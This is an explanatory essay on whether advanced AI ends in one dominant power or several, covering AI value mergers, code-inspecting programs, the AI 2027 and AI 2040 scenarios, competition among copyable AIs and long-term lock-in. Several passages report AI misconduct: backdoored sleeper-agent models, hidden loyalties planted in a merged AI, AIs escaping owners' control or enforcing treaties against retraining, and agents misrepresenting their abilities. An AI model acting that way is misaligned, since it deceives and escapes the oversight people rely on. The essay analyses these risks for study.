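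Suppose A and B start with equal weights and disagree about whether a new reactor design will work. Once the outcome is known, the machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to that outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

| Result of the test | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's new weight | B's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 80% | 40% | 67% | 33% |
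| Failure | 20% | 60% | 25% | 75% |

A expects its weight to average 0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 25%, or about 58%, and B expects the same for its own weight. Like two people betting against each other on a football match, each side thinks it has the better of the deal, so both prefer this arrangement to fixed weights.

If each side repeated its forecast for ten similar tests and eight succeeded, A's weight would rise to 97%. A merger of equals could therefore end up serving almost nobody but the better forecaster, which would give the other side a strong reason to leave. Dai's original proposal averaged the two AIs' beliefs as well as their goals. Critch's result implies that averaging beliefs can leave both sides worse off by their own estimates, because it rules out the bet.

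### Programs that read each other's code

AIs might be able to enforce an agreement without merging if they could inspect each other's code. Suppose two AIs each choose whether to arm. If neither arms, each gets 50 units. If both do, each gets 40. If only one does, it gets 90 and the other gets nothing. Each AI is better off arming whatever the other does, so both arm and get 40.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied such games when each player submits a program that can read the other's program. One possible program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and arms otherwise. If both AIs submit it, neither arms. An AI that submitted anything else would face an armed opponent and get at most 40, so neither gains by changing its program, and the agreement is self-enforcing.

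Requiring identical text is strict, since one extra space would start an arms race. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) proposed a less strict program in *Robust Program Equilibrium*. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates whatever the other program does. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's choice. Two programs of this kind can contain different code and still cooperate. Each simulation may start another, but the chain ends when one program cooperates unconditionally, after about 20 simulations on average, and every program above it then cooperates too. An AI that always armed against such a program would average 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 40 = 42.5, less than the 50 from cooperating.

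If two AIs could reliably inspect each other's code, they could get many of the benefits of a merger while remaining separate powers. But the code they inspect has to be the code that runs their weapons, so somebody must also inspect the hardware. Sharing code could also expose flaws that the other side could attack. An AI might behave well in a simulation because it could tell it was in one.

### Proving goals and finding hidden copies

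Dai thought that checking a newly built AI would be much easier than proving what an existing AI is running. Two AIs could agree on a design for a new one, build it where both could watch, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut themselves down. If they transferred the resources in 100 equal steps, a side that stopped partway would be at most one step ahead.

With today's methods, watching a common AI being built wouldn't be enough to verify its goals. Developers train an AI on huge amounts of data instead of writing its goals line by line, and they can't reliably read its goals from the finished model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A party to a merger could try to plant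 a similar hidden loyalty in the common AI. Superintelligent AIs might have better tools for examining models, which would reduce this risk, but they might also be better at hiding such loyalties.

Either side could also keep a secret copy of its old self, or build a successor elsewhere before the merger. In the 60–40 example, suppose a hidden copy seizes everything for its side with probability *q*. With probability *d*, the common AI finds the copy and cancels that side's share. Otherwise nothing happens. A would gain 40 or lose 60, so it gains on average by hiding a copy if *q* is more than 1.5 times *d*. B would gain 60 or lose 40, so it gains on average if *q* is more than two thirds of *d*. The weaker partner therefore has more to gain by cheating and needs closer watching.

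### Agreeing on the weights

Even two AIs with perfect verification would have to choose the weights. In the example, the bargaining range runs from 48 to 68 units for A. Dividing the units by the odds of winning gives A 60, while equally splitting the 20 units that war would destroy gives A 58.

A side can also improve its terms by making war more destructive. If B built a weapon that would destroy 80% of everything in a war, fighting would be worth only 12 units to A and 8 to B. An equal split of the 80 units saved by avoiding war would give A 52 and B 48. AIs that expected to bargain this way would have a reason to build such weapons, which would make war far more destructive if negotiations failed.

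AIs that couldn't fuse could each rewrite their goals to match a common one, perhaps with a trusted third party confirming that all had done so. SayIt's *Conversation with plex* (2025) describes the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, as this kind of singleton. Its superintelligent Minds remain separate but have merged values, and they would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. Bostrom adds that advanced minds might come to share the same values without negotiating, which would also produce a singleton.

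Dai noticed that once repeated agreements had left only two groups, no third party would remain to check the final agreement. The process might therefore stop at two powers.

### Human owners and everyone else

An AI that obeys its owner can merge with a rival only if the owner agrees to give up control of it permanently. An elected government would have particular trouble agreeing to this because it can't easily bind its successors.

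In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI that people can shut down or change apparently couldn't merge with one they can't control. If merging gave AIs a large advantage, those under human control would be at a disadvantage. The argument depends on AIs being able to merge early. If they became better at coordinating only gradually, people would have time to notice and change the rules.

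Dai also uses the idea against Robin Hanson's argument that people should care more about AIs' respect for law than about their values. Hanson compares humans in a world of much more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. The humans would have few skills to offer, but they could live well if the law that keeps the peace among the robots also protected their savings. Dai replies that AIs with merged goals wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people who had no weight in the combined goal would have little protection.

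### Voluntary unions of states

States have sometimes merged without conquest, usually because they feared an outside threat. The political scientist William Riker compared federations in *Federalism* (1964) and concluded that the leaders who proposed a union wanted to extend their control without fighting. Those who accepted wanted protection from a military or diplomatic threat, or a share in the gains from aggression. In *Uniting States* (2011), Joseph Parent treats union as a last resort for states that need to balance against a threat. He expects it when the threat is severe, likely to last and about equally serious for every member.

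Parent's cases include the United States and Switzerland, which survived, and Gran Colombia and the union of Sweden and Norway, which didn't. Gran Colombia broke up around 1830, soon after Spain lost its wars against the South American independence movements. Sweden and Norway separated peacefully in 1905. Even the unions that survived involved force. Switzerland adopted its federal constitution in 1848 after a short civil war, and the United States fought a much longer one to stop its southern states from leaving.

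Severe danger doesn't guarantee a union either. In June 1940, with German armies advancing through France, the British government proposed that Britain and France become one country. The French cabinet rejected the offer, and France asked for an armistice within days.

These unions also had to settle how much weight each party would get. When England and Scotland united in 1707, English negotiators offered Scotland 38 seats in the new House of Commons. The Scots wanted more, and the two sides settled on 45 out of 558. The American states gave large states more votes in the House of Representatives but every state two senators. Small states feared that the others might later change the deal, so under the Constitution no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. AIs that permanently fixed each party's weight would go further, since Americans can still amend most of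 their constitution.

If unions need an outside threat, two blocs that together made up the whole world would find it hardest to unite, because no one would be left outside to threaten them. They would also no longer have Dai's trusted third party. A shared danger, such as an AI that had escaped everyone's control, might take the place of the outside threat.

### Mergers of AI companies

Companies merge far more often than states do, partly because courts protect the people who give up control. In June 2026, SpaceX signed a binding deal to buy the maker of the AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion, paid entirely in shares (Dina, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, 2026). SpaceX now includes Elon Musk's AI venture, formerly xAI. In an all-share deal, the owners of the smaller company receive part of the combined one. If the buyer were worth 19 times as much as their company,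 they would own 5%. They don't need to trust the buyer's intentions much, because they can sell their shares or sue.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The deal gave Cursor access to SpaceX's large stock of AI chips and gave SpaceX a popular product for programmers. Musk's AI venture had won few business customers before then, so the merger may increase the number of companies that can compete with the leaders. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, rivals it is trying to catch.

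Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about $12.9 billion. The deal raises a different concern because customers of Nvidia's competitors also use the platform. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* carries an October 2026 Reuters report, based on two unnamed people, that the Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia has said that Hugging Face will keep working with other chip, cloud and AI companies. Such investigations often take years, and this one may lead to no action.

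The deal hadn't closed by mid-November, when the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, raised questions about it (Pragya, *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, 2026). Huang had strongly supported open models. A promise to keep Hugging Face open depends partly on who runs Nvidia. Two AIs that merged their goals would be trying to remove this kind of dependence on who is in charge.

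A government can block a merger between companies or attach conditions to it. Nobody has that authority over the United States and China, or would have it over AIs that had escaped their owners' control.

### A common AI to enforce a treaty

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes a merger between the AIs of two rival countries. In one of its two endings, the American AI serves the people who control it, while the Chinese AI has goals of its own. The two AIs design a new one, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the countries, whatever orders or retraining it later receives. In the other ending, neither AI is loyal to people. Their Consensus-1 appears to enforce a peace treaty but serves the AIs that made it, and it eventually kills almost everyone.

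The two governments couldn't easily tell which version of Consensus-1 they were getting, since they would depend on AIs to design it and to check the design. The plan also becomes harder with more AIs, because two AIs that reached an agreement would have to bring in the others or overpower them. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* questions the assumption in *AI 2027* that a single company dominates American AI. That assumption didn't match the industry at the start of 2026.

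The same research group, the AI Futures Project, recommends a very different arrangement in its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it by ten years. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the plan would also make AI companies more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries.

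Under Plan A, people enforce the agreement. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Alexander, who helped with the writing, describes a joint set of rules backed by chip tracking and data centre inspections. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a system with no single global regulator. The countries would put data centres in third countries, and each would hold switches that could turn off the other's. If either broke the deal, it would lose much of the computing power it needed to exploit its advantage. The switches would have to keep working after a surprise attack, as nuclear submarines do, or the side that used them first would win.

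Plan A would leave the United States and China as separate powers, so it is closer to Tennenholtz's programs than to a value handshake. It could also fail in ways that a completed merger couldn't. *A short summary of AI 2040* lists the collapse of the initial treaty, slow progress on verification methods, and a secret Chinese project among the possible problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a full draft of a similar treaty, acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that the treaty would hurt industry and financial markets.

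Critics also doubt the scenario's economics. Faster, Please!'s *Week In Review #41* calls its growth figures absurd, since the economy grows by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037. According to the newsletter, ordinary constraints and public anger over lost jobs would probably prevent this. Without that growth, both governments would have less reason to keep the deal.

Plan A's supporters think a secret project would almost certainly fail if inspections worked, because it could hide only a small share of the world's chips, but a fixed share becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. Suppose a project hid 1% of the chips that the largest permitted training run uses today. If better algorithms kept cutting the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, as they have recently, the project could match today's largest run after a little over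 four years. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites over the ten-year delay, or the two countries would have to slow algorithm research as well.

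## Competition and selection among AI systems that can be copied

AI systems that neither fight nor merge will still compete for customers, chips and electricity. Raising and training a human worker takes about twenty years, but a company can copy an AI worker in minutes and switch off copies that earn less than they cost to run. A kind of AI that earns more than it costs could therefore spread very quickly. One kind might end up doing nearly all the work, though that wouldn't necessarily mean only one power remained.

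### Wages when workers can be copied

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if brain emulations like those Shulman describes arrived before anyone could build human-level AI from scratch. He called these emulations uploads, and later ems.

He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She will make a copy of herself if the copy would find life worth living on what it could earn. The copy doesn't need savings, because it can borrow the price of its hardware. As long as lawyers earn more than the least she would accept, she keeps making copies, and each copy lowers wages. A few uploads who think this way are enough to bring wages down to about the lowest that any of them will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, even though more lawyers are working than before, and a large share of those working are copies of one person.

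In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson divided the wage for each kind of job into three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra payment it takes to get two ems to compete for the job. Common jobs would pay the least because their training cost is spread over the most copies. Suppose that hardware costs $2 an hour, training costs $1 million and each copy works 2,000 hours. With a million copies, training adds almost nothing, and the wage is about $2 an hour. With only 100 copies, training adds $5 an hour, and the wage is at least $7.

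Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of ems, or emulated human brains, most of which work most of the time for close to what it costs to keep them running. Employers copy whole teams together, and most ems are temporary copies that end after a short task. An AI built from scratch might need even less pay, because its owner could run it without asking whether it found life worth living.

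### Who gains when labour is abundant

When workers become plentiful, the things they work with become more valuable. In a standard economic model, workers get 60% of output and the owners of machines get 40%. If the number of workers rises 100-fold and the number of machines stays the same, output rises about 16-fold. Each worker earns about 84% less, and each machine earns its owner about 16 times as much.

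For AI workers, the scarce machines would probably be chips. Suppose an hour of an AI's work is worth $20 to customers and uses 50 cents of electricity. If anyone can copy the software but chips are scarce, people who want to run copies will bid the rent on a chip up to nearly $19.50 an hour. The AI's "subsistence wage" is then almost $20, and nearly all of it goes to the chip's owner. If factories can make as many chips as anyone wants at a cost of $1.50 an hour, the price of the work falls to $2, and the gain goes to customers and to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as land and power plants.

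Hanson therefore expected total wealth to rise while wages fell. People who owned a variety of assets could stop working and still get richer, partly from the loans that uploads repaid. In a post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan says he and Hanson came to agree almost completely that machines would earn only subsistence while the much smaller number of humans lived well above it. But many people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson proposed taxing uploads and giving the money to those who would otherwise lose.

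Whether cheap copying concentrates power depends heavily on who owns the chips. A few cloud companies now hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. If that continued, falling wages would make them richer compared with everyone else, whichever AI did the work.

### How a small advantage takes over

Copying also changes which AIs exist. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs will meet the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection:

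- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Companies and armies will adapt AIs to their own needs, which produces variation. Developers reuse designs and training data, and new models learn from the outputs of old ones, so traits are retained even without exact copying. Customers keep the AIs that work best for them, which gives some variants an advantage. Hendrycks also points out that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, and AIs could go through many generations in the time it takes to raise one child.

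Selection among AI systems depends on what counts as an individual. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the training of one model as its development, like an animal growing up. On this view, selection acts on finished models and their lineages, as developers copy, modify, distill or abandon them.

The standard mathematics of selection is called replicator dynamics. Suppose that AIs of type A multiply at rate *a* and those of type B at rate *b*, and that *x* is A's share of the total. Then

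d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*a* − *b*).

The ratio of A's numbers to B's, *x*/(1 − *x*), is A's odds. It grows exponentially at the rate *a* − *b*, so its logarithm rises along a straight line:

ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)] = ln[*x*₀/(1 − *x*₀)] + (*a* − *b*)*t*,

where *x*₀ is A's share at the start. Only the difference between the growth rates matters.

Suppose type A AI systems spend everything they earn on more copies, and their number grows continuously at 10% a month. Type B systems spend a tenth of their earnings on something else, such as art or the welfare of their human owners, and grow at 9%. If the two types start in equal numbers, A outnumbers B by 99 to 1 after *t* months, where 0.01*t* = ln 99, or about 4.6. That is about 460 months, or 38 years.

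| Difference in monthly growth | Time to go from half to 99% | Time to go from one in a million to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 383 years | 1,534 years |
| 1 point | 38 years | 153 years |
| 10 points | 3.8 years | 15 years |
| 100 points | 4.6 months | 18 months |

A habit that puts AI systems at a large competitive disadvantage disappears quickly, while one that causes only a small disadvantage can last for centuries. A new type that starts as one in a million systems takes only four times as long to reach 99% of the population as one that starts as half of it.

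Growth at 10% a month couldn't last for 460 months, because it would multiply the population about 10²⁰-fold. Once the chips ran out, type A could still drive out type B by bidding up chip rents until A only broke even and B shrank by 1% a month, but only if B had to rent. Owners of chips whose property was safe could spend everything they earned on art and keep their share indefinitely.

No AI model has yet had 38 years to take over. The median leading model has recently stayed in the lead for about seven weeks, and a one-point advantage would increase its odds by less than 2% in that time. A small advantage matters only if a lineage keeps it through many generations of models.

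### One type, one owner or one decision-maker

A forecast that one AI will dominate can mean that one type of AI does nearly all the work, that one owner holds nearly all the AIs, or that one decision-maker controls what they do. Only the third case would be a singleton.

| Situation | Types of AI | Owners | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies all run the same open-weight model | One | Many | Many |
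| One fund owns every AI company but can't direct their managers | Many | One | Many |
| Different AIs, with different owners, obey a treaty that nobody can break | Many | Many | One |

Nearly all exported bananas are Cavendish, a variety whose plants are close to genetically identical, yet rival companies grow and sell them. Hendrycks gives a similar example from software. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome. Chrome's technology spread, but Google didn't gain control of Microsoft.

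Copies may be closer rivals than strangers, because they compete for the same jobs. Hanson expected some families of copies to be loyal and others to fight constantly. He also suggested that a family might limit its numbers to keep its wages up. Suppose a family has 10,000 members, each member costs $2 an hour to run, and the hourly wage is $20 minus a tenth of a cent for every member. Each member then earns $10 an hour. One more copy would earn about $8 an hour above its running cost, but it would lower everyone's wage by a tenth of a cent, costing the others $10 an hour in total. If the member who made the copy could keep the $8, it would gain while the family as a whole lost about $2 an hour. If members kept doing this, the family would grow to 18,000 and the wage would fall to $2.

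Identical copies have one advantage in making deals, since programs that can check that they share the same code can agree to cooperate. But two copies of an AI that work for opposing sides in a lawsuit have different instructions and clients, and cooperating would mean betraying at least one client.

### What keeps several types in existence

In the example, type A wins because it has the same advantage everywhere and keeps it forever. Usually at least one of these conditions fails.

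Different types of AI can do best in different jobs. Hendrycks argues that groups of specialists often do better than groups of identical members, just as an army needs nurses and technicians as well as fighters. Conditions may also change before one type displaces the others. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked why so many species of plankton live together in the same water, when competitive exclusion, the principle Carneiro applied to political units, should leave only one. He suggested that the seasons change the water too quickly for any species to displace the rest. New chips and new kinds of work could have the same effect on AIs.

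An advantage can also shrink as a type spreads, partly because a common type is a more attractive target. The Gros Michel was the main export banana until a fungus destroyed plantations across Latin America, and the Cavendish replaced it. Hackers would similarly have more reason to look for flaws in an AI that everyone used. Suppose type A grows 3 percentage points a month faster than type B when A is rare, and this advantage falls by 0.04 points for every 1% of the market A holds. At equal shares, A still grows one point faster, as in the earlier example. But the advantage disappears when A reaches 75% of the market, and above that A would lose ground, so the two types could coexist indefinitely.

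Rivals can also copy the feature that gives a type its advantage. Bacteria pass genes directly to one another, so antibiotic resistance can spread through several species without any of them replacing the others. Similarly, AI developers can distill a rival's model or borrow its methods. If B's owners removed a twentieth of the remaining difference each month, an initial one-point advantage in monthly growth would raise the logarithm of A's odds by only 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 in total. A's share would rise from 50% to about 55% and level off. Such copying makes the types more alike, but it keeps more owners in business.

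### Experiments with evolving populations of AI agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built markets of 20 AI agents that solved arithmetic problems. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable agents.

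In one market, each wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent broke even if it was right 80% of the time. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token an agent wrote cost one unit. A third group had no money, and two randomly chosen agents were replaced each round. Pilgrim and his co-authors ran each version ten times for 25 rounds.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, last round | Final agents descended from the leading founder |
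|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 443 | 47% |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 160 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 383 | 32% |

When wrong answers cost money, the agents' instructions came to include lines such as "Double-check your calculations". When tokens cost money, one set of instructions read "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy collapsed because the agents needed to write out their working to get the right answer, and the market paid them whether they did or not. The agents couldn't have planned any of this, because they never learned how the market paid them, received no feedback and had no memory.

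The group without selection shows how much change could come from the rewriting alone. Its accuracy also rose, though not by a statistically significant amount, so selection probably explains only part of the improvement in the first market. The leading founder's descendants still grew from 5% of this group to 32% by luck, and in a population this small, luck alone would eventually leave only one lineage.

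In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, Pilgrim et al. found that every final agent descended from one founder. But each agent still had its own account and could go bankrupt while its relatives prospered, so 20 competitors remained even after one lineage had won. These competitors were very simple, since they didn't trade, set prices or talk to one another, and the study tested only one model and one kind of task.

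A larger simulation suggests that variety can survive when new types keep appearing. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users whose AI assistants play games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user compares results with a randomly chosen user and is more likely to copy the other's assistant if it did better. Even when the difference in scores is as large as possible, the user copies only about 73% of the time. With occasional random changes, no single type took over, and the population kept fluctuating around a typical mix.

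AI agents that start out the same can come to behave differently. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put AI agents in a simulated world where they gathered energy and could reproduce. When resources were plentiful, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps, and agents that had started under the same conditions came to differ in how much energy they put into reproducing.

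### Whether human values would survive

If competition removes whatever doesn't help an AI to spread, it might also remove much of what people care about. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways this could happen. In the first, uploaded minds replace more and more of their abilities with specialised software that works better, until an advanced economy runs with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. In the second, minds survive but stop playing, joking and making art. Bostrom thought people evolved some of these activities partly to show off their abilities, which minds that could inspect one another directly wouldn't need to do.

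Hanson expected a milder version. An upload that made copies recklessly would go broke, so he thought the most successful lineages would invest well over the long run. They would give up "frills" that didn't make them more productive, but they wouldn't be as poor as possible. They would also worry less about deletion, treating it much like forgetting a party after getting too drunk. Investors could speed this up by lending to the people who already had the most extreme values. Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that if employers copied only a few people, they would choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", making most of the human detail in Hanson's picture close to the opposite of the truth.

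Hendrycks worries most about selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends harm. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. If 1% of AIs had the looser instruction and their number therefore grew five percentage points faster each month, they would outnumber the others after 92 months. They would stay at 1% if courts caught and shut down enough of them to remove that advantage.

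Others answer that competition also produced human kindness. Groups whose members trust one another can defeat groups whose members don't, so people evolved to feel affection and guilt, and built societies with laws against stealing. AIs that competed might come to cooperate for the same reason. But their cooperation wouldn't have to include people, who might have little to offer them. Very capable AIs might also keep their promises only as long as they calculated that doing so benefited them.

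The evidence so far is mixed. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which AI agents played a giving game over ten generations, with the more successful half surviving each generation. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. These agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

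People might also choose which AIs to copy. Stuff compares this with how people domesticated dogs, cattle and wheat. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in 2026 that AI could evolve faster than living things, because an AI can pass on what it has learned and redesign itself without waiting for lucky mutations. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that evolving AI is still domesticated rather than feral, so it isn't yet a Darwinian threat.

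Human choice is only a partial safeguard, because breeders often get traits they didn't want. Pugs have trouble breathing because people bred them for flat faces, and the agents in Pilgrim's second market became useless because their buyers paid for short answers without checking them. Müller and his co-authors want people to keep centralized, absolute and complete control over AI reproduction, according to an account of their paper published by HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network. Such control would need an authority that every developer in the world had to obey, and that authority would be close to a singleton.

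## What would keep a singleton, or many powers, in place

An authority that could control how AI systems reproduce would also have to keep that control. Empires have rarely done so for long. Judging from Taagepera's figures, a large empire had about a 0.5% chance of breaking up in any given year. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, a singleton would need that yearly chance to be about one in ten million, roughly 50,000 times lower.

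Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AI could make rates this low possible. They think institutions run by artificial general intelligence could perfectly preserve a detailed statement of their goals, and would probably keep pursuing those goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

### Preserving a singleton's goals

Human institutions change partly because their members die, and successors read the founders' instructions differently or fight over who should take charge. An AI doesn't age, and an institution could store a complete copy of the mind it wanted to keep in charge. If the running version changed its aims, the institution could replace it with the stored copy and so could avoid a succession crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this with scriptures and constitutions, which have helped religions and governments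 survive for centuries because people could copy the texts unchanged.

Error correction could protect the stored copies. Suppose an archive holds nine copies, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in any year. A single copy would last a thousand years on average. But if the institution replaces any copy that disagrees with the majority every year, the archive can fail only if at least five copies go bad in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 8 trillion in any given year, and about 1 in 8 million over a million years.

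This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A hacker who broke into all nine could rewrite them together, and so could an insider who controlled the software that compares them.

Preserving goals also doesn't settle what they require in new circumstances. A founder who left rules about factories and armies may have said nothing about minds that split into a million parts. The institution could wake a copy of the founder and ask, but the copy's answer would depend on what the institution's advisers told it about the world. Over many consultations, the advisers could change the institution's policies without altering its stored goals.

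In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He had no in-depth technical report to support it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. *AGI and lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote, makes the case in more detail. But its claim is about what AI would make feasible, and nobody can test whether an institution would last a million years.

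### Ruling without people's cooperation

A ruler also needs people to carry out orders. Dean Ball, whose team at OpenAI studies how free societies could adapt to advanced AI, argues that power has always rested on the cooperation of many people. Rulers needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state, and taxpayers to fund it. Any of these groups could refuse, so rulers had to bargain with them. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, AI systems could replace the officials, and the output of data centres could replace taxes on human work. Ball warns that people could keep voting but have no say.

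Automated forces might make mass refusal of orders impossible, but they could also make it easier for someone to steal the whole army at once. An officer plotting a coup today has to win over other officers one by one, and any of them might report the plot. If every robot ran the same software, one backdoor could give a plotter control of them all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack on an automated army can give the attacker control of the army's weapons, whereas most attacks only destroy them.

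A coup that captured everything would replace the ruler but leave the singleton in place. A coup would break up the singleton only if the rebels captured part of its forces and held it against the rest. Rulers who divided control among several trusted people to prevent a coup would make such a split more likely. If five council members each commanded a fifth of the robots, for example, a serious quarrel might split the singleton into five powers.

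Distance would make rebellion easier. News of a revolt 10 light years away would take 10 years to reach the centre, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light would need another 20 to get there. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that a centre could still overrun defiant colonies while it was growing and innovating quickly, because it could send richer and more advanced forces after them. Once growth and innovation slowed, it would lose that advantage. In a 1998 mailing-list message, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who had slipped ahead would rise roughly exponentially with their lead.

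A singleton could try to make every colonist share its goals and help stop any neighbour from abandoning them. If it had 10,000 colonies and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping control, there would be a 63% chance that at least one escaped. The singleton would then depend on nearby colonies to respond, since its own forces would arrive too late.

### What many powers would need

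Several powers can last only if the rate of consolidation is low, and they last forever only if it falls quickly enough. A simple way to see what determines the rate is to multiply three chances:

*c* = (a leader gets an opening) × (its rivals' defences fail) × (no coalition stops it).

Suppose a leader gets an opening to take over in 10% of years, defences then fail half the time, and coalitions respond too late a fifth of the time. The chance of a takeover is then 1% a year. Halving all three chances would cut it to 0.125% and raise the chance of staying multipolar for a century from 37% to 88%.

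But the three chances may not be independent. A sudden breakthrough in AI could give the leader an opening, make its rivals' defences obsolete and leave no time to form a coalition. If every opening came from such a breakthrough, the rate would be close to 10% a year, and the world would almost certainly not stay multipolar for a century.

Better defences lower the risk of one power taking over only until somebody invents a weapon that gets past them. Drone swarms may be an example, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that they are currently much cheaper to build than to defend against. If a new kind of weapon appeared every decade, and each had a 5% chance of letting one power disarm the rest, a multipolar world would have a 60% chance of lasting a century but only a 0.6% chance of lasting a millennium. For the danger to fade, defences would have to improve faster than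 attacks for as long as people kept inventing weapons.

Small leads give any one power fewer chances to take over. But leads have to stay small every year until technology approaches its limits, because a power needs only one large lead to take over.

A verified agreement could lower the yearly chance of a singleton by limiting AI development or automated armies. The table assumes that this chance is 5% without a treaty, and that nobody replaces a treaty that collapses.

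| Yearly chance of a singleton while the treaty holds | Yearly chance that the treaty collapses | Chance of staying multipolar for a century |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | No treaty | Under 1% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
| 0 | 2% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 90% |

Halving the treaty's chance of collapse doubles the chance that the world stays multipolar, while making the treaty work perfectly as long as it holds barely raises that chance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two countries could make a treaty very durable by building their automated armies to obey it, even if both later regretted the treaty.

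New powers can replace those that disappear. Suppose a world has three powers and one disappears about every 50 years. Without newcomers, it would take a century on average to get down to one. If a new power also appeared about every 50 years whenever there were fewer than five, it would take about 350 years. If one appeared every 25 years, it would take about 1,100. A leader that kept newcomers out, for example by buying up most of the world's chips, could speed up consolidation without attacking anyone.

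But letting more people build powerful AI has its own dangers. Ball argues that a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm millions would not have the right balance of power either. He would rather have enough strong actors to check one another than as many as possible.

A coalition makes takeover by a single power less likely only if it forms in time and against the right power. In ancient China, the alliance that crushed Qi fought the wrong power and so helped Qin.

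### Space settlement

The contest could end for good once powers began to settle other stars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that less than a minute of the Sun's output could accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light. The probes, each carrying the information and machinery to start a new civilisation, could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade. According to the paper, a star system would probably be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first might keep it indefinitely.

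A leader too weak to destroy its rivals might still become the single dominant power by stopping them from leaving Earth, for example by controlling most of the solar energy near the Sun. Its rivals would survive on Earth while the leader took nearly everything else. But it would have to maintain the blockade until its own settlements were too strong to dislodge, which could take thousands of years, or millions for distant galaxies. If its rivals had a 0.1% chance each year of getting a probe out, the blockade would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

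If several powers managed to launch probes into space, they might stay independent forever. Hanson expects even moderately developed colonies to defend themselves with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. An attacker might have the resources to destroy a colony from a distance, but that would leave little to capture. Consolidation could then nearly stop, even without a treaty.

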